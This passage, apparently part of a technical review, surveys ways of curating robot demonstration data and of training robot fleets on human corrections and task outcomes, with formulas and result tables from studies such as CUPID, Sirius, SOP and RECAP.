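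Extra information can therefore make a policy worse, and the usual check, comparing its predictions with held-back recordings, may not reveal this. Mandlekar and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their policies the gripper's speed and the joints' positions and speeds. For policies working from exact object positions, success fell by 49 to 88 per cent. They suspected that the policies had fitted details irrelevant to the task.

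People usually continue the movement they were just making, so a policy trained on their demonstrations can come to rely on the record of recent movement. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that a policy with a long history may continue past movements regardless of whether the parts line up. To reduce this reliance, a helper disturbs the target or the path during recording so that the operator has to recover. A takeover has much the same effect, since it interrupts the robot just when continuing would be wrong.

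A cue can also come from how a company organises its recordings. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, reproduced such a cue on a physical robot that had to take a book from a shelf. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull the target out vertically, and otherwise it could pull horizontally. Both motions appeared equally often in the data, but most horizontal pulls happened in front of a white background. When tested in front of that background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts. In a fleet, a policy could similarly link the colour of a site's tables to one operator's way of working if that operator always worked there.

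### Scoring a demonstration by its effect

Every one of the bookshelf demonstrations was a success, so nobody looking through them would have seen anything to delete. Agia and colleagues instead estimate how each demonstration affects the policy's results, without retraining the policy once for each. Their method, CUPID, works as follows:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the task, 25 times on a physical robot or 100 times in simulation, and mark each attempt +1 for success or −1 for failure.
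3. For every action in a demonstration and every action in an attempt, estimate the influence of one on the other: how much more likely the robot would have been to take its action if the demonstrated action had counted slightly more in training.
4. Add up a demonstration's influence on each attempt, multiply by +1 or −1, and average over all attempts.
5. Rank the demonstrations, remove the lowest, and retrain. The same ranking can pick the most useful items from a batch of new recordings.

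The influence in step 3 comes from a formula that predates robot learning:

influence = −∇log π(a′|s′) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a)

(s, a) is a situation and action from the demonstration, and (s′, a′) is a pair from the robot's attempt. The first term describes how the probability of the robot's action changes with the network's weights, and the last describes how the training error on the demonstrated action changes with them. H measures how sharply the total training error curves, which determines how far the weights would move. H is too big to compute for a large network, so CUPID uses an approximation.

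Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot made one successful attempt and one failed one. Demonstration A has a total influence of 0.3 on the success and 0.1 on the failure, so its score is (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 0.1. Demonstration B has a total influence of 0.1 on the success and 0.4 on the failure, so its score is (0.1 − 0.4)/2 = −0.15. B is removed first because it contributed more to what the robot did when it failed than to what it did when it succeeded.

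On the bookshelf, the method removed many of the horizontal pulls in front of white, and success rose from 44 to 84 per cent. On a rope-tying task with recordings of mixed quality, it raised success by 38 per cent over the original policy. These tests used 25 attempts for each policy, so the percentages are uncertain, but the bookshelf gain is too large to be due to chance.

Agia and colleagues filtered robomimic's six-operator recordings to train diffusion policies, a newer type than robomimic's, and the results depended heavily on the task. For lifting a cube, about 15 per cent of the demonstrations were enough. For passing the hammer, a policy trained on less than a third of the demonstrations beat a published diffusion policy trained on the full set. But on the nut task, removing almost any demonstration, even one from the weakest operators, made the policy worse. The choice of data therefore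 still matters with newer policies, and no fixed share of a pool is safe to delete.

Filtering is still needed with large pretrained models. When the researchers fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on the rope-tying data, it performed better with the filtered set, even though they had chosen that set using a smaller policy. The model's general knowledge was not enough to keep poor demonstrations from hurting its performance.

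Two other methods use cheaper evidence. DemInf, from *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025), needs no test attempts. It favours demonstrations that increase the mutual information between situations and actions:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) measures how unpredictable they remain once the situation is known. The score is high when actions vary widely overall but people always act the same way in the same situation. Demo-SCORE, from *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), trains a classifier to distinguish situations in successful attempts from those in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations that most resemble the successful attempts.

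In Agia and colleagues' tests, DemInf was the best at finding the recordings that robomimic labels as high quality, but policies trained on CUPID's choices matched or beat those trained on DemInf's. On the bookshelf task, failed attempts tended to have a book on top, so Demo-SCORE's classifier associated the book with failure. The actual cause was what the policy had learned about the white background. CUPID's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* reports clear gains for Demo-SCORE on its own tasks.

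CUPID has weaknesses too. Scoring a whole collection takes about as much computation as training a policy. It also scores demonstrations one at a time, so it may keep ten that teach the same thing. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that a straightforward use of influence scores was noisy and favoured redundant examples, which left parts of the task poorly covered. The paper therefore scores each recorded action by its largest influence on any single test example instead of its average influence on all of them, so an action that matters only in a rare situation keeps a high score.

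### Whether filtering discards useful variety

A filter for consistency is most likely to go wrong in rare situations. Agia and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The robot could slide the bin or pick it up and place it, and operators had demonstrated sliding twice as often. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked, a change that wasn't visible from outside. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time.

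DemInf rated the lifting demonstrations as lower in quality because lifting takes more steps and varies more from one recording to the next. The policy still relied on sliding after DemInf's filtering. Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs some successful attempts to learn from. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations and removed enough of them for the policy to succeed in 84 to 88 per cent of attempts. Adding a measure of consistency to CUPID's score had helped on the rope task and on robomimic, but on this task it made the policy slide again.

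The objection to consistency filters is therefore sound, at least when conditions change after the recordings are made. Filtering by outcome only partly avoids the problem. It can reveal a shared bias that causes failures, but it can only choose among actions that some operator took. If every operator had slid the bin, there would have been no lifting demonstrations to keep.

Open X-Embodiment combined existing datasets from 22 kinds of robot into 2.4 million recordings. For DROID, 50 people spent a year recording 350 hours with robots in 564 scenes. In *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) review studies of such large, multi-site datasets and conclude that policies cope better with new places when training covers more environments and objects, while further demonstrations in the same environment soon stop helping. But variety did not always help. Shi and colleagues report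 that OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, improved after its developers removed DROID from the training data.

Shi and colleagues' own experiments suggest which kinds of variety in the data are worth having. The researchers drew three samples of equal size from AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million recordings from one type of robot. They pretrained a model on each sample, then fine-tuned all three models for the same four tasks.

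| Pretraining sample | Average score |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the scenes | 0.33 |
| The tenth of the tasks closest to the test tasks | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |

The broadest sample gave the best results even though 59 per cent of its recordings showed the skills needed in the tests, compared with 71 per cent in the sample of related tasks. Variety in the type of robot was less useful. A model pretrained only on AgiBot World scored 0.43 on five tasks with a different robot. The same model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, which included that robot, scored 0.38, although it was better at folding shorts. AgiBot World also used skilled operators and stricter checks, so the comparison shows that a mixture of robots is unnecessary, but not that it is harmful.

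These results suit a fleet of identical robots, which can encounter many scenes without mixing robot types. But new sites usually bring new operators, so useful variety in scenes comes with harmful variety in how operators work. One way to keep only the useful variety is to even out speeds without changing the paths, as Shi and colleagues do. Another is to filter only late in training. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* advises using Demo-SCORE only for the final stage, because it can narrow the range of situations covered, and earlier stages may benefit from a wide range. DemInf's developers warn that, when applied across many tasks, their method could keep data from only the easiest ones.

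Newer collections are much larger than DROID, but they contain video filmed by people at work and no robot actions. Amirian and colleagues' *HubEgo-100K* has 10,124 hours from 12,227 contributors, and Egocentric-100K has about ten times as many hours. The first release of *HubEgo-100K* reports no tests of policies trained on its videos, so it does not yet show how much a robot benefits from variety among people.

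### Filtering takeovers

Corrections are a hard case for any filter based on consistency. They happen in unusual situations, with few similar recordings to compare, and the right response to a jam may look like an odd way to place a charger. None of the scoring experiments above tried it on takeovers. The simplest filter uses the flag that records who was in control, and Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, compared it with the alternatives. In two simulated tasks, a person decided when to take over and a planning program supplied the correcting movements. After four rounds of 25 attempts each, policies trained in three ways had these success rates, in per cent:

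| Training data | Putting away strawberries | Fetching a radio from a fridge |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the policy's own actions | 10.8 | 88.0 |
| Everything, with takeovers given more weight | 78.8 | 71.6 |
| Demonstrations and takeovers only | 92.8 | 90.0 |

Keeping the policy's own actions in the training data ruined one policy and hardly affected the other. The radio task used a large pretrained model, while the strawberry task used a smaller policy trained from scratch on that task, so either the model or the task could explain the difference. Dropping the policy's own actions was the safer choice for both tasks. But a program made the corrections in this test, so the takeovers contained none of the clumsiness that people add.

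Ai and colleagues also had three people with different amounts of experience correct a physical robot that hung mugs on a rack. Each person supervised 25 attempts in each of three rounds. The share of time under human control, counted from the start, fell from 16.1 to 11.8 per cent for one operator, from 34.6 to 19.9 for another and from 16.4 to 14.7 for the third. This suggests that the policy came to need less help, even with the operator who at first controlled the robot about twice as much as the others, but it could also mean that the operators became more patient. Ai and colleagues did not compare a policy trained on all three people's corrections with policies trained on one person's, so the experiment does not show whether combining the three styles would have helped or harmed a shared policy.

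## Physical robot fleets that imitate the corrections

Engineers had a working method for learning from takeovers on one robot before they applied it to fleets. Liu and colleagues called their version Sirius and trained each new policy while the previous one was deployed. Later fleet systems keep this loop of takeovers and retraining, but they differ in which recorded frames the policy is trained to copy and in how their reported results change as fleets grow.

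### Four kinds of frame

Sirius sorts recorded frames into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the robot's last actions before a takeover, and all its other actions. In training, each frame gets the weight

weight = intended share of its class / actual share of its class

Each type of frame is weighted by its intended share of the data divided by its actual share. Corrections have an intended share of one half, demonstrations keep their actual share, frames just before a takeover get none, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. If the data are 10 per cent demonstrations, 15 per cent corrections, 5 per cent frames from just before takeovers and 70 per cent other robot actions, a demonstration frame has a weight of 1, a correction frame 0.5/0.15 = 3.3, a frame just before a takeover 0, and any other robot frame 0.4/0.7 = 0.57.

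The zero reflects the operator's reaction time. Liu and colleagues' operator needed about two seconds to respond to a mistake, and the robot took about 15 actions in that time. The method drops those 15 actions but treats the robot's other actions as reasonable, because every recorded attempt succeeded, with human help if necessary.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two physical ones, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. Each test had three rounds, each ending when the operator had supplied a third as many frames as the original demonstrations contained. On all four tasks, the policy's unaided success rose over the rounds while the operator's share of the frames fell. Liu and colleagues report that Sirius had success rates 8 per cent higher in simulation and 27 per cent higher on the physical robot than the best earlier methods. One of these methods also gave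 corrections extra weight but did not separate out the frames before a takeover. The physical results come from one training run per method and 32 attempts per task.

Further simulations tested the weights. Removing the special treatment of any class made the policy worse. Success peaked when corrections made up half of the training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections and a larger one leaves too little variety in the data.

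They also looked at what to delete when storage runs out, a problem that grows with every robot added. They kept only 500 attempts, out of more than 3,000 on one task and 1,600 on the other. Of five deletion rules, only discarding the attempts with the fewest takeovers matched training on everything. This rule also halved the training needed to reach 90 per cent success. Discarding the oldest attempts did worse, even though weaker policies had produced them.

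Each task had only one operator. The two-second allowance and the moments chosen for takeovers therefore reflect one person's reactions and tolerance for risk.

### Ten robots and one learner

*SOP* replaced the rounds with a continuous stream of data and the single arm with ten two-armed robots. In a three-hour session, four robots restocked grocery shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. All ten started from a pretrained VLA that had been trained further on 160 hours of demonstrations, 100 of them for restocking. The shared training program adjusted the parts of the model that handle vision and movement but left the language part fixed.

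At every training step, the program has to choose between new recordings from the robots and the old demonstrations. It does so as follows:

1. It gives each task an equal share of the examples.
2. For each task, it averages the training loss, a measure of how badly the policy fits the recorded actions, over the last 200 steps. It does this separately for new and old data.
3. It computes the share of that task's examples to draw from the new data.
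4. If the share is below 20 per cent or above 80 per cent, it uses that limit instead.

The formula in step 3 is

new share = e^(α × new loss) / (e^(α × new loss) + e^(old loss))

The factor α is greater than 1, which favours the new data. With invented values of 1.5 for α, 0.4 for the new loss and 0.2 for the old loss, the new data's share is e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.2) = 1.82 / (1.82 + 1.22), or 60 per cent. In a batch of 300 examples covering three tasks, each task gets 100, of which 60 are new.

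The share of new data depends only on the difference between α × new loss and old loss, and it reaches the 80 per cent limit when that difference is about 1.39. When both losses are small, the mixture stays close to half and half. If both fell to 0.05 in this example, the new share would be 51 per cent. The rule also doesn't account for why a loss is high. When the loss on the new data is high, the program draws more of them, whether they contain situations that the policy has not yet mastered or clumsy corrections that are hard for any policy to fit.

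Trained with human-gated DAgger, the shared policy succeeded in 94, 96 and 98 per cent of attempts on the three kinds of work, with 200 attempts at restocking and 50 at each of the other two. These rates were higher than those of the starting policy, human-gated DAgger without the continuous updates, and the same system using RECAP, a method that judges actions by their outcome.

Throughput, which *SOP* defines as completed attempts per hour, roughly doubled. *SOP* counts failures and timeouts as completed, so a policy could raise its throughput by failing quickly, but with success rates this high, quick failures cannot explain much of the gain. The figure leaves out the time people spent resetting the scene, which a business would have to pay for.

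Three hours of supervised running took the half-trained policy to 80.0 per cent success, compared with 61.2 per cent after 80 more hours of demonstrations. But demonstrations still helped: policies that started with more of them reached higher success rates after the same amount of correction.

*SOP* also states that its policies folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse. This is encouraging because three-hour sessions cannot reveal slow deterioration. However, the statement appears only in the introduction, without a success rate or a number of robots, so it is weaker evidence than the counted attempts.

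To measure the effect of fleet size, the project trained only on restocking, in three-hour runs with one, two or four robots. The table's last column is the number of robots times the minutes needed.

| Robots | Success after 180 minutes (%) | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-minutes to reach 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5 | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7 | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 71.7 | 287 |

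Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one, although *SOP* calls this scaling near-linear. They were 1.8 times as fast as two, which is closer to linear. The figure for one robot is also uncertain, because that policy finished only half a percentage point above the 80 per cent target, and a slightly unlucky test could have left it below the target for the whole session.

### When a larger fleet stopped helping

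*Learning from Fleet Experience*, published nine months later, used human-gated DAgger with up to 16 robots on a single task. The project used its 96-robot fleet only later, without corrections. Each task had its own policy, and each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size. The engineers tested every policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. Six human operators also did each task 120 times by remote control. The table shows success rates in per cent.

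| Source of corrections | Flower arranging | Clothes folding | Phone charging | Stool assembly | Phone packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | 35.8 | 65.0 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 robot | 85.8 | 76.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 robots | 90.8 | 80.8 | 59.2 | 80.0 | 32.5 |
| 8 robots | 98.3 | 85.8 | 59.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| 16 robots | not tested | not tested | not tested | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| All fleet sizes combined | not tested | not tested | 60.0 | 81.7 | 79.2 |
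| Human operators | 90.8 | 82.5 | 71.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

The corrections raised average success from 36.3 to 81.0 per cent, counting only the best policy for each task. No single fleet produced that average, and on the three hardest tasks the best policy came from pooling the recordings of all the separate runs.

With one robot, training on the corrections destroyed a fairly good stool-assembly policy and most of what the phone-charging policy could do. The engineers suggest that the policy overfitted to one workstation and one person, which is plausible but combines two causes. An experiment could separate them by having four people take turns correcting one robot, and one person correct four robots in turn, with the same number of corrections in each case. Testing each policy on its own training robot as well would show whether it had failed to learn the task or had learned it only for that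 robot.

Forgetting is another possible cause. At this stage, the policy imitated only the human parts of takeovers and the training data no longer included demonstrations, so a few corrections from one table might have overwritten what the policy had learned from them. Repeating the one-robot run with the demonstrations added back would test this.

Larger fleets helped up to a point. Phone charging succeeded in 71 of 120 attempts with four robots and again with eight, although one test robot improved from 39 successes to 43 and the other fell from 32 to 28. Phone packing improved greatly up to eight robots and then hardly at all. The success rate for stool assembly fell from 80.0 to 63.3 per cent when the fleet grew from eight robots to 16, a drop too large to explain by chance in the test attempts.

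The engineers suggest limited human attention and changes in the data collected as possible explanations for the levelling off. If attention is the cause, operators should take over later and miss more failures as each watches more robots. Recording robots per operator, takeover delays and missed failures would show whether this happens. Keeping 16 robots and doubling the number of operators would be a more direct test.

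Bad corrections alone are less likely to have caused the fall, because the combined policy for stool assembly learned from the recordings of every run and succeeded in 81.7 per cent of attempts. Each robot collected for the same time, so roughly half of that policy's data should have come from the 16-robot run. Those recordings were evidently usable, at least alongside others. Something may instead have gone wrong in training the 16-robot policy. Training several policies on the same recordings would show how much the results vary.

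The operators' own skill may also limit how well the policy performs. On four of the five tasks, the best policy was within eight percentage points of the human average. A policy that imitates people is unlikely to do much better than they do, although training only on successful attempts gives it some advantage. The six operators also differed widely in skill. On phone packing, the weakest succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two others in 19. If skill is the limit, training on corrections from only the best operators should improve the policy. The hardware and the model were not the limit on phone charging, because the project's later stage, which imitated the robots' own successes, reached 97.5 per cent.

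In *Learning to Fold*, Larchenko (2026) describes building a tool during a robotics competition to correct a clothes-folding policy in simulation, where remote control is awkward. By the time the tool worked, the policy folded better than its operator could, so the corrections helped little. On a physical robot, which Larchenko could steer more easily, corrections became one of the project's most useful tools.

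### Why the two scaling tests disagree

The two tests reached different conclusions, but both gave every robot the same amount of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. Neither test can show whether four robots improve a policy more than one robot running four times as long. The results in *SOP* hint that they may not, since four robots used 65 per cent more total robot time than one to reach the same success rate. But the training program also had less than half as long to train on the four robots' data, so it may not have used all of it.

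The two papers also cover different numbers of robots. *SOP* never had more than four robots on one kind of work, even in its ten-robot session. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also found gains up to four robots, on all five tasks, and the gains levelled off only with larger fleets. *SOP* leaves open whether its scaling would continue in much larger fleets.

The claim of near-linear scaling also uses a different measure, the time needed to reach 80 per cent success, whereas *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports success at the end of training. A larger fleet can reach a fixed target sooner even if every fleet eventually stops at the same level. In *SOP*'s own final success rates, the second robot added 8.2 percentage points and the next two together added 3.8, though some slowing is inevitable as success approaches 100 per cent.

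The real conflict is over what one robot can do. A single robot's data gave *SOP* a policy that succeeded 80.5 per cent of the time, while in the other project it left three policies close to zero. Several differences could account for this:

- *SOP* drew at least a fifth of each task's training examples from old demonstrations, which guards against forgetting.
- Restocking involved more than 500 different objects, so even one robot saw considerable variety. Stool assembly repeated the same few movements with the same parts.
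- *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested on robots that had contributed no data. *SOP* does not mention setting any robots aside.

Sirius fits this pattern. It also learned from one robot and one operator, kept its demonstrations in the mixture, and improved in every round. This makes forgetting a plausible cause, but Sirius used different tasks and a different model, so its results cannot confirm it.

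A fairer test of fleet size would compare one, four and 16 robots using the same total time, such as 48 robot-hours. It would keep the number of robots per operator and the number of training updates constant, and test on robots outside the fleet. Any remaining advantage for the larger fleets would then come from the variety of robots, workstations and people. A company, however, may care more about finishing in three hours with 16 robots than about saving robot time.

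### Which frames to copy

The fleets also differ in what they take from each recording. *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses an example only if a person supplied all thirty of its actions. This rule excludes very short takeovers and favours long ones, whose later parts resemble ordinary demonstrations. A 60-frame takeover in the middle of an attempt contains 31 possible examples, or 21 if engineers discard the first ten to avoid the jerk at the switch. A 150-frame takeover leaves 111 after the same cut, which is more than five times as many examples from a takeover two and a half times as long.

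The same project's filter for badly fitted examples sets a cutoff in each batch at either a chosen percentile of the losses or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. The engineers had noticed that 5 to 10 per cent of examples had unusually high losses. *SOP* does the opposite and draws more new data when the policy fits that data badly. The two rules could be combined, since *SOP*'s applies to a whole collection and the filter applies to single examples. But an operator takes over because the policy's action is wrong, so the most valuable correction may be the one that differs most from what the policy would have done, and the filter could discard it.

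*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether to copy the policy's own actions at all, using a wheeled two-armed robot that had to fold a cardboard box and hang up a jacket. The first policy learned from people who did the tasks themselves while wearing grippers like the robot's. An operator then corrected the robot in two rounds, each with 60 successful attempts per task. After each round, the researchers trained one policy on the complete attempts and another on only the corrections, adding the original human demonstrations to both. The table shows average percentage progress through the two tasks, with 20 test attempts per task.

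| Robot data used in training | Before corrections | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attempts | 6.8 | 50.7 | 79.8 |
| Corrections only | 6.8 | 47.3 | 69.8 |

Training on the complete attempts worked better, but the gap after round one is small given how few tests were run. Both policies also trained on the same second-round attempts, so at least one learned from corrections of another policy's mistakes, which may have distorted the comparison.

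The result is the reverse of what Ai and colleagues found in simulation, where keeping the policy's own actions ruined one of two policies. The type of demonstration may explain part of the difference. The people in *Pixel-UMI* recorded where their hands went but not how hard they pushed, so the researchers had to estimate the robot's commands from the movements. A policy cannot learn how hard to press a cardboard flap from such data. The robot's own successful stretches were unusually valuable because they contained real commands. Even without any human demonstrations, a policy trained on the complete robot attempts reached 73.4 per cent. Demonstrations given by remote control already contain real commands, so the policy's own actions add less.

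Complete attempts also include the mistakes that led to each takeover. Sirius removes the frames that contain those mistakes and keeps the rest of the robot's actions. The box-and-jacket experiment did not include this compromise.

*FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep some of the policy's own behaviour. It leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and trains a small network to choose the random noise from which the policy produces its actions. For each correction, it runs the policy's calculation backwards to find noise that would have led to the human's action. Corrections are rare, and a network trained on them alone fits those few situations too closely, so every training batch contains equal numbers of corrections and examples from the policy's successful unaided attempts. On 12 simulated tasks, average success rose by 25 percentage points after 50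 attempts with optional corrections.

Murray and colleagues give corrections the same half share as Sirius does, but mix them with different data. *SOP*'s formula also tends towards an even split when losses are small, but the split is between new and old recordings, and the new ones include the robots' own actions. Half seems a sensible starting share for corrections, though the direct evidence that it beats other shares comes from Sirius's two simulated tasks. A fleet with far more corrections might need a different balance.

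Weights can also vary within a class. For the physical final of the folding competition, Larchenko weighted the frames of corrected attempts by how close they were to a takeover. This avoids a sharp boundary between frames that count and frames that don't, and it helps when the operator's exact reaction time is unknown.

Larchenko also weighted whole sources of data. The organisers' 500 demonstrations, recorded on a set-up much like the one used for judging, made up 60 per cent of each training batch. Larchenko's own 321 demonstrations and 471 corrected attempts, recorded on a robot with different cameras and lighting, made up 30 per cent, and simulation made up the other 10 per cent. Because Larchenko's recordings contained more frames than the organisers', each frame appeared in training about a fifth as often as one of theirs. Larchenko kept these recordings because they were the only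 source of recoveries. Fleet operators face a similar choice when one site supplies most of the corrections but differs from the places where the robots will work next.

The policy came second in the final after little more than a week of work on the physical robot. Larchenko did not test the weighting rules separately, so it is unclear how much they contributed to this result.

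## Physical robot fleets that judge actions by their outcome

Across the five tasks in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policies trained on corrections succeeded in 81.0 per cent of attempts on average, and the six human operators in 80.7 per cent. The match is partly luck, since the policies did better than the operators on three tasks and worse on two, but imitation tends to bring a policy to about the operators' level. The training loss measures how closely the policy reproduces the recorded actions, not whether, for example, the phone box ended up shut. Amin and colleagues add that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed, because operators step in to prevent failures, not to save time.

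To do better than its operators, a policy needs other evidence of which actions were good. Outcome labels are the easiest to collect, but one label covers thousands of actions, and the learning method has to estimate which of them affected the outcome.

### Telling the policy which actions were good

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained *π*0.6* with a method called RECAP. It gives every step a reward of −1, except that the last step of a successful attempt gets 0 and the last step of a failed one gets a large penalty. In a successful attempt, the total reward from any moment onwards is therefore minus the number of steps left. A value function learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction, using the total that followed in each recorded attempt as its target. It outputs probabilities over 201 possible values, which are scaled by the length of the longest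 attempt at the task.

The advantage of an action compares two predictions:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value after N steps − value now

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps when the robot picks up a shirt, and 920 more after the robot has taken 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 920 + 1,000 = 30, because the robot got 80 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps. If the shirt slips and the prediction is still 1,000 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50.

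An action counts as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task. Amin and colleagues describe the threshold as the 30th percentile of the value function's predictions. Two later projects that rebuilt the method chose a threshold that counted 30 per cent of actions as good. During training, the policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" with good actions and "Advantage: negative" with the others. When the finished robot runs, the policy always receives "Advantage: positive".

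Suppose that 80 per cent of recorded grasps in some situation are slow and 20 per cent are quick, and that a tenth of the slow grasps and six tenths of the quick ones count as good. Among good grasps, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12), or 40 per cent, are slow and 60 per cent are quick. A policy asked for a good action will therefore grasp quickly three times as often as the people and robots in its data did. Engineers can strengthen the effect with an exponent β:

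new probability ∝ p(action) × [p(action, given good) / p(action)]^β

With β = 1, this gives the 60 per cent above, and with β = 2, quick grasps rise to 90 per cent. Amin and colleagues normally use 1 because large values of β can make a robot's movements too aggressive. They omit the text from some training examples so that the policy also learns the ordinary probabilities, which the formula needs.

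Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. More than 90 per cent of attempts succeeded on every task except folding varied laundry. RECAP more than doubled throughput on varied laundry and espresso, and cut failures by about half, compared with the policy that had learned from demonstrations of the task. Throughput here counts only successful attempts per hour, whereas in *SOP* it also included failures. Two other reinforcement-learning methods trained on the same data had much lower throughput than RECAP on T-shirts and shorts.

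Some gains needed no human corrections. In T-shirt folding, four robots collected 300 unaided attempts in each of two rounds, and throughput rose by half. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 unaided attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections per round. Its throughput fell in the first round, then doubled in the second. Amin and colleagues tested each policy in the setting where they collected its data, so these results do not show how it would perform at a new site.

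RECAP counts all corrections as good, although the value function could judge them like any other action. The 2026 version of the paper no longer justifies this by assuming that experts always correct well. It compares the rule with DAgger's treatment of expert actions and lists it among the choices that worked but may not be the best. It recommends using corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would not have tried.

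The rule gives operators' habits more influence than their share of the data. If corrections make up 10 per cent of the actions and 30 per cent of the rest count as good, corrections are 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.27), or 27 per cent, of all good actions. Because the robot is always asked for good actions, a clumsy correction affects its behaviour almost three times as much as its share of the data would imply. In the human study behind *Q-OIL*, nearly a third of takeovers left the robot further from its goal, and RECAP would have marked all of those takeovers as good.

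### Treating corrections like any other experience

LWD, the method in *Learning while Deploying*, treats human corrections the same way as the robot's own actions. It stores them together and judges both by whether the attempt succeeded. Wang and colleagues trained one shared policy for eight tasks. Four involved restocking a grocery store. The other four, which typically took three to five minutes each, were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

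Training began with 652.5 hours of recordings, just over half of which were demonstrations. Another 128 hours came from earlier policies, and 188 hours showed people deliberately exploring ways to fail. About a third of the total was failure data, which behaviour cloning cannot use. After this offline stage, 16 robots collected about 60 robot-hours of new data over four hours, while training continued on an even mix of old and new recordings.

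The only reward is 1 for success. A network called the critic scores each run of thirty actions in the situation where it begins. The score is roughly the chance of eventual success, with a small deduction for every step still to go. The critic learns as follows:

1. A second network looks at a situation and predicts the range of scores that the critic gives to the actions recorded in similar situations.
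2. The program takes a point in this range as the value of the situation. During the fleet run it starts from the 90th percentile and moves lower when the second network is unsure.
3. The critic's target for a run of actions is any reward received during the run plus the discounted value of the situation that follows it.
4. The critic moves its score towards that target, and the process repeats with new examples.

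Suppose the recordings show three ways of freeing a jammed charger, scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Their average is 0.47, but their 90th percentile is 0.9. The 90th percentile is the better guide if the policy can learn the best of the three. Repeated updates pass credit for a closed box back to earlier and earlier actions. An attempt that began well but failed late is still useful, because the critic can join its beginning to a better ending from another attempt.

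The policy then has to move towards actions with higher scores. It produces actions by removing noise in small steps, and training through all of these steps at once is expensive and unstable. LWD therefore calculates which small change to the finished action would raise its score, and converts this into a separate training target for each step. The aim is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/λ)

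where the old probability comes from a frozen copy of the policy trained on demonstrations. Wang and colleagues set λ to 2. By this formula, an action certain to succeed gains a factor of only e^0.5, or 1.65, over one certain to fail. The policy therefore stays close to what people demonstrated, and improvement has to build up over the 180 to 300 choices in a long task.

The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

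| Method | Four restocking tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LWD, offline stage only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LWD, after the fleet run | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Almost all of LWD's lead comes from the long tasks, where human-gated DAgger scored slightly lower than SFT on making tea (0.60 against 0.64). On packing shoes, however, human-gated DAgger scored 0.90 and LWD 0.92. The long-task figures include partial credit, so they are not success rates. Evaluators gave each part of the task 1 for clean work, 0.5 for a minor flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure. A robot that completed seven of eight parts perfectly but never served the tea would score 0.88.

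LWD also had more training data than human-gated DAgger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. Human-gated DAgger trained on the demonstrations and its own 60 robot-hours, while LWD also had the recordings of failures and of earlier policies. These extra recordings do not explain the whole lead, because LWD's long-task score rose by 0.12 over its offline policy during the fleet run, while human-gated DAgger's rose by 0.05 over SFT. But learning from outcomes was not enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted range of scores with a single number, as in an earlier method, LWD's long-task score after the fleet run was 0.78, about the same as RECAP's.

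LWD's handling of corrections may hide some mistakes. If a robot jams the charger and an operator frees it in ten seconds, the attempt still counts as a success. Wang and colleagues' discount is 0.9999 per step, so those ten seconds, or 300 steps, lower the score by only about 3 per cent. The critic's estimate after a jam will therefore be only slightly lower, which is accurate once the policy can free the charger itself but too high before then. Operators could correct the estimate by letting some attempts fail unaided after a jam. RECAP has a similar weakness, because its value function also learns from attempts that operators rescued.

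### Practising where the fleet fails

The later stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience* used no new corrections. Its method, failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning (FERT), imitates the robots' own successes and uses no value function.

A policy can improve by copying its own successes, because actions that work are more common in successful attempts than in all attempts. Suppose a robot grips a charger high half the time and low half the time, and succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts with the high grip and 50 per cent with the low one. Then 64 per cent of its successes use the high grip. A policy that copies them will grip high 64 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent after another round, without anyone having to know that the high grip is better.

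A phone-packing attempt contains thousands of routine frames, however, and only a few that cover the difficult part. FERT uses failures to find those frames:

1. After a failure, the program takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt stopped.
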